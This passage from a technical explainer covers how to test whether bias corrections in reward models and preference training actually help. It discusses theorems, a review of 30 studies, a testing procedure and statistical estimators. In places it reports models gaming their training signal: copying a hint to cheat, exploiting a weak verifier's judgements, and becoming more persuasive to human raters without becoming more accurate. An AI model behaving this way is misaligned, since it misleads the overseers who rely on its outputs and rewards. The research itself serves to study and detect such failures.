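Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough here partly because the model had one main way to cheat, copying the hint, which worked on every prompt. The proof that the correction works assumes that audits cover every kind of accepted mistake the model produces. If audits miss one kind, training can keep reinforcing it.

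## How to test whether a correction helps

Developers usually fit a correction on a fixed set of answers and then check it on similar answers. For example, if they estimate how much the reward rises with length and subtract that amount, the corrected reward no longer rises with length on those answers, so the check passes by construction. Training then leads the policy to give different answers, for which the fitted amount may be wrong.

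Whether a correction helps can depend on the answers used to fit it. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward model whose score followed a curve as answer length changed, so the slope differed between short and long answers. They kept the starting model and correction method the same and changed only the average length of the answers used for fitting. A correction fitted on short answers raised true reward by 0.14, and one fitted on answers of typical length lowered it by 0.10. The two fitted slopes had opposite signs, so the first correction rewarded length and the second penalised it.

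A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test still gives some information about the quality of the policy optimised against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of fixed answer pairs, had a rank correlation with policy quality of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

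### Four starting models with the same audit

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no check on the audit distribution can always identify the outcome of a correction, even if it uses each answer's features, its score before and after the correction, and its true reward. Cases can match on all of this information and still have different outcomes.

The proof uses answers with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length from the sum. In the audit answers, the three features are independent and each has a variance of 1.

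The proof then varies only the starting model, whose answers may have correlated features. By the earlier formula, removing a length weight of 1 changes the average of any other feature by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length. The table shows the results for $\beta=1$.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
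|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another bias shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any score computed from the audit answers is the same in all four rows. A developer who accepts the correction on that score is wrong in the last two rows, and one who rejects it is wrong in the first two. (Confidence falls in the middle rows. If its correlation with length were −0.5, it would rise by the same amount, and true reward would change exactly as before.)

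The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also relies on audit answers that differ from the starting model's own. If developers draw the audit answers from the starting model and know $\beta$, they can weight each answer by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimised policy would do.

That method works only under light optimisation. With normally distributed scores, the effective size of the weighted sample is about $e^{-2K}$ times its original size, where $K$ is the optimised policy's KL divergence from the starting model. A thousand answers to a prompt are equivalent to about 368 at $K=0.5$, 18 at $K=2$ and less than one at $K=5$.

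### What would be enough

A second theorem by Lamparth and colleagues gives a test that does identify which of the four outcomes a correction produces. Developers optimise one policy with the correction and one without, then measure true reward and every other bias on both policies' answers. The proof is short because these measurements define the four outcomes.

Developers need a correction because they can't measure true reward cheaply enough to train on it. But a measurement that is too slow or expensive for training may still be practical for a test. Experts can grade a sample of answers, and some tasks have exact checks. When accuracy is near 50%, about 1,600 graded answers from each policy give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

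Other tasks need a substitute for true reward, and the policy may have learned to exploit the substitute too. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on a weak language-model verifier's judgements of whether answers met a list of criteria. During training, a panel of stronger judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the verifier newly credited as met, rising from 39% to 65%. Human graders can also be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) found that training on human feedback made models more persuasive to raters with limited time but barely changed how often the models were right.

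Developers need to track biases other than the one they corrected to tell whether a correction did harm, because their measures of true reward are usually incomplete. In the length-penalty experiment, the multiple-choice test missed the harm, but the rise in stated confidence was a reason to look further.

### What 30 studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training.

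| Evidence about the optimised policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the work did not track a stated list of other biases | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on true reward | 13 |

None of the 30 gives enough information to certify a success by the second theorem's standard. None measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers, although a length penalty is likely to affect that confidence.

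For three of the five works that show a fall, the evidence comes from published results. Singhal and colleagues balanced preference data by length. On one dataset, the correlation between reward and length barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62, yet the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons against a policy trained the ordinary way. On another dataset, the policy trained on balanced data won 57%. When Bu and colleagues tried the same approach, their policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, and its answers averaged 125 tokens, versus 198 for the starting model.

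In the third work, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. At one setting of $\beta$, the win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. They called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither judgement accounts for variation between runs.

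For the other two works, the falls appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the debiasing methods. The original post-hoc calibration paper reported favourable results throughout, including length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher after training.

How a method is tested can also change whether it appears to help. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and discards the length output. Its developers found that the resulting policies beat ordinary ones at the same answer length. Bu and colleagues found no advantage, with 28% wins and 31% losses, but they compared policies at the same training step. A third team measured a 12% win rate for ODIN, against 19% for ordinary training and 17% for the starting model. Since ODIN did worse than the model it started from, the team may not have reproduced the method properly.

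Lamparth and colleagues both proposed the standard and applied it, so their finding that no work met it needs some caution, although they counted the probe that three of them helped develop among the five failures. A missing measurement also isn't evidence of harm, and a reader who trusts the quality measures in the twelve works with gains can reasonably conclude that those corrections helped.

### A testing procedure

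These steps combine the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues with the earlier points about equal optimisation.

1. Train a baseline without the correction, from the same starting model and on the same data. Use several random seeds for both versions.
2. Compare the policies at equal optimisation. For best-of-n, use the same $n$. For reinforcement learning, save the policies at several points in training and compare those with the same KL divergence. Report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction.
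3. Repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families. If the correction was fitted to data, also refit it on answers labelled by a different group of annotators.
4. Measure true reward on fresh answers from every policy, using graders or checks that had no part in the reward.
5. Decide in advance which other biases to track, and measure them on the same answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Refusals and formatting are also easy to count.
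6. Test several strengths of the correction at equal KL divergence, to tell excessive strength from lost information.

A full test takes a lot of compute because developers need 32 training runs to cover two starting models, four seeds, a baseline and three correction strengths. They can screen corrections first with best-of-n, which requires no training, but they still need to test any correction that passes in a training run, because best-of-n and training can favour different answers.

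Using fewer seeds would save compute but make the results less reliable. The interval for trivia accuracy under the stronger length penalty was wide, 29% to 52%, mostly because the four training runs differed from each other. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give an interval of about three points either way.

Testing many biases and correction strengths also produces false results. If a correction affects none of ten independent biases, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant shift at the 5% level. Lamparth and colleagues accept these extra false alarms to miss fewer real shifts. Similarly, if five strengths all have no effect, the best of them will still appear to beat the baseline by 1.16 standard errors on average, assuming their errors are independent. Developers should therefore choose the strength on one set of prompts and confirm the result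 on another, with new training runs if possible.

A correction that passes has caused no detectable shift in the biases on the list. It may still have strengthened a bias that nobody measured.

### Getting more from a few trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference, the approach behind the earlier PPI++ estimates, can reduce the number of trusted labels such a test needs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* how to get valid confidence intervals from a few labels and many model predictions, without any assumptions about the model.

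Suppose experts grade $n$ of a policy's answers, and an AI judge checks those answers and $N$ others. The estimate of the policy's accuracy is

$$\hat p=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

where $\bar Y_n$ is the share of graded answers that are correct, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the judge's pass rates on the ungraded and graded answers. Both samples come from the same policy, so the two pass rates are equal on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed weight $\lambda$, even if the judge is poor.

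The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, which can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, instead choose the weight that minimises the variance. A formula in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives the resulting variance as a share of the variance with labels alone:

$$1-\frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2$$

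where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The next table applies this to the two judges from the earlier example, with 200 graded answers, 10,000 ungraded ones and a true accuracy of 50%.

| Judge accepts (correct / incorrect) | Standard error, labels alone | Standard error, weight of 1 | Best weight | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20% | 3.5 points | 2.8 points | 0.69 | 2.5 points |
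| 60% / 50% | 3.5 points | 4.8 points | 0.10 | 3.5 points |

The better judge makes the 200 labels as useful as about 390, while the weak judge makes them as useful as only 202. The weak judge does harm at a weight of 1 because that weight is more than twice the best one. The noisy penalty also does harm above twice its best weight.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show in theory and experiments that adding the judge with the tuned weight is essentially never worse than using the labels alone. The theory applies to large samples, because developers have to estimate the weight from the same data, and it requires the graded and ungraded answers to come from the same distribution.

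Reusing labels after training breaks that requirement. Suppose developers grade 200 answers from the starting model and then train against the better judge. The policy's accuracy falls to 30%, but its wrong answers become more persuasive, and the judge now accepts 75% of them. The pass rate rises from 55% to 79.5%. With the old labels and the old weight, the estimated accuracy is

$$0.50+0.69\times(0.795-0.55)=0.67$$

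with a 95% interval of about five points either way. The estimate has risen by 17 points while true accuracy has fallen by 20.

If experts grade 200 answers from the new policy, the estimate is centred on 30% again, and the best weight falls to 0.19 because the judge is less informative about these answers. So developers can use prediction-powered inference to compare finished policies, as long as they collect new labels for each one.

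### Blending corrected and uncorrected estimates

Other methods reduce noise by allowing some bias. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) blends results from randomised experiments, which are unbiased but noisy, with results from observational data, which are more precise but may be biased. Developers could blend a corrected estimate with an uncorrected one in the same way.

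Suppose the corrected estimate is unbiased with variance $v$, and the uncorrected one has a bias of $b$ and negligible noise. If the uncorrected estimate gets a weight of $k$, the mean squared error is

$$(1-k)^2v+k^2b^2$$

The best weight on the uncorrected estimate is $v/(v+b^2)$, where $v$ is the variance of the corrected estimate and $b$ is the bias of the uncorrected one. If the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5 points and the bias is also 5 points, the best blend weights the two estimates equally. Its root-mean-square error is 3.5 points, compared with 5 for either estimate alone.

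This weight works well only if the bias stays small. If the bias grows to 20 points and the weight stays at one half, the typical error is 10.3 points. The blend does worse than the corrected estimate alone once the bias exceeds 8.7 points.

Developers seldom know the bias, so they have to estimate it from noisy data. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* found that its blends beat the experimental data alone in every condition tested. A follow-up, *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022), uses a blend guaranteed to lower the squared error if a stated condition holds. But the guarantee covers the total error across several subgroups, so it can still grow in one of them. For a single quantity with normally distributed errors, no such guarantee is possible, because any blend that lowers the error when the bias is small must increase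 it at some larger bias.

Testing for bias first doesn't avoid this trade-off. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) describes a procedure that pools the two sources unless their difference is statistically significant. Suppose the corrected estimate again has a standard error of 5 points, and the uncorrected one is so precise that the pooled estimate is nearly equal to it. If the uncorrected estimate has no bias, the procedure lowers the typical error from 5 points to 2.6. If it has a bias of 10 points, a test at the 5% significance level misses the bias almost half the time, and the typical error rises to 7.8.

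*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) describes three ways to combine data from new and past experiments, one of which starts with a similar test. The other two don't use a test and work well when the bias is small. Labels from earlier models could serve as the past data, but only if the new model makes similar errors.

### Why these guarantees do not cover training

Each of these guarantees concerns average error over a population that doesn't depend on the estimate. But when developers train a policy on a corrected reward, training changes which answers the policy gives, and answers that the reward overrates become more common.

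Suppose a correction cuts the mean squared error on the starting model's answers from 1 to 0.5, but overrates one answer in 10,000 by 10 points. That flaw adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error, and an audit of 1,000 answers would miss it 90% of the time. If the other answers to a prompt all get about the same score, training at $\beta=1$ raises the share of overrated answers from 0.01% to 69%.

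If the corrected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every possible answer, the policy that maximises corrected reward minus the KL penalty scores at most $2\varepsilon$ below any other policy on true reward minus the same penalty. This is because switching between the two rewards changes each policy's score by at most $\varepsilon$, so the gap between two policies changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. But a sample of answers can't show that a learned reward is this accurate on every answer, because the worst errors may be on answers that the starting model almost never gives.

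Without that limit, developers have to keep measuring as the policy changes. This is why the occasional exact checks in the arithmetic experiments had to continue throughout training. If developers use the new labels to adjust the correction, those labels become part of the optimisation too, so the final test needs labels that weren't used in any earlier decision.
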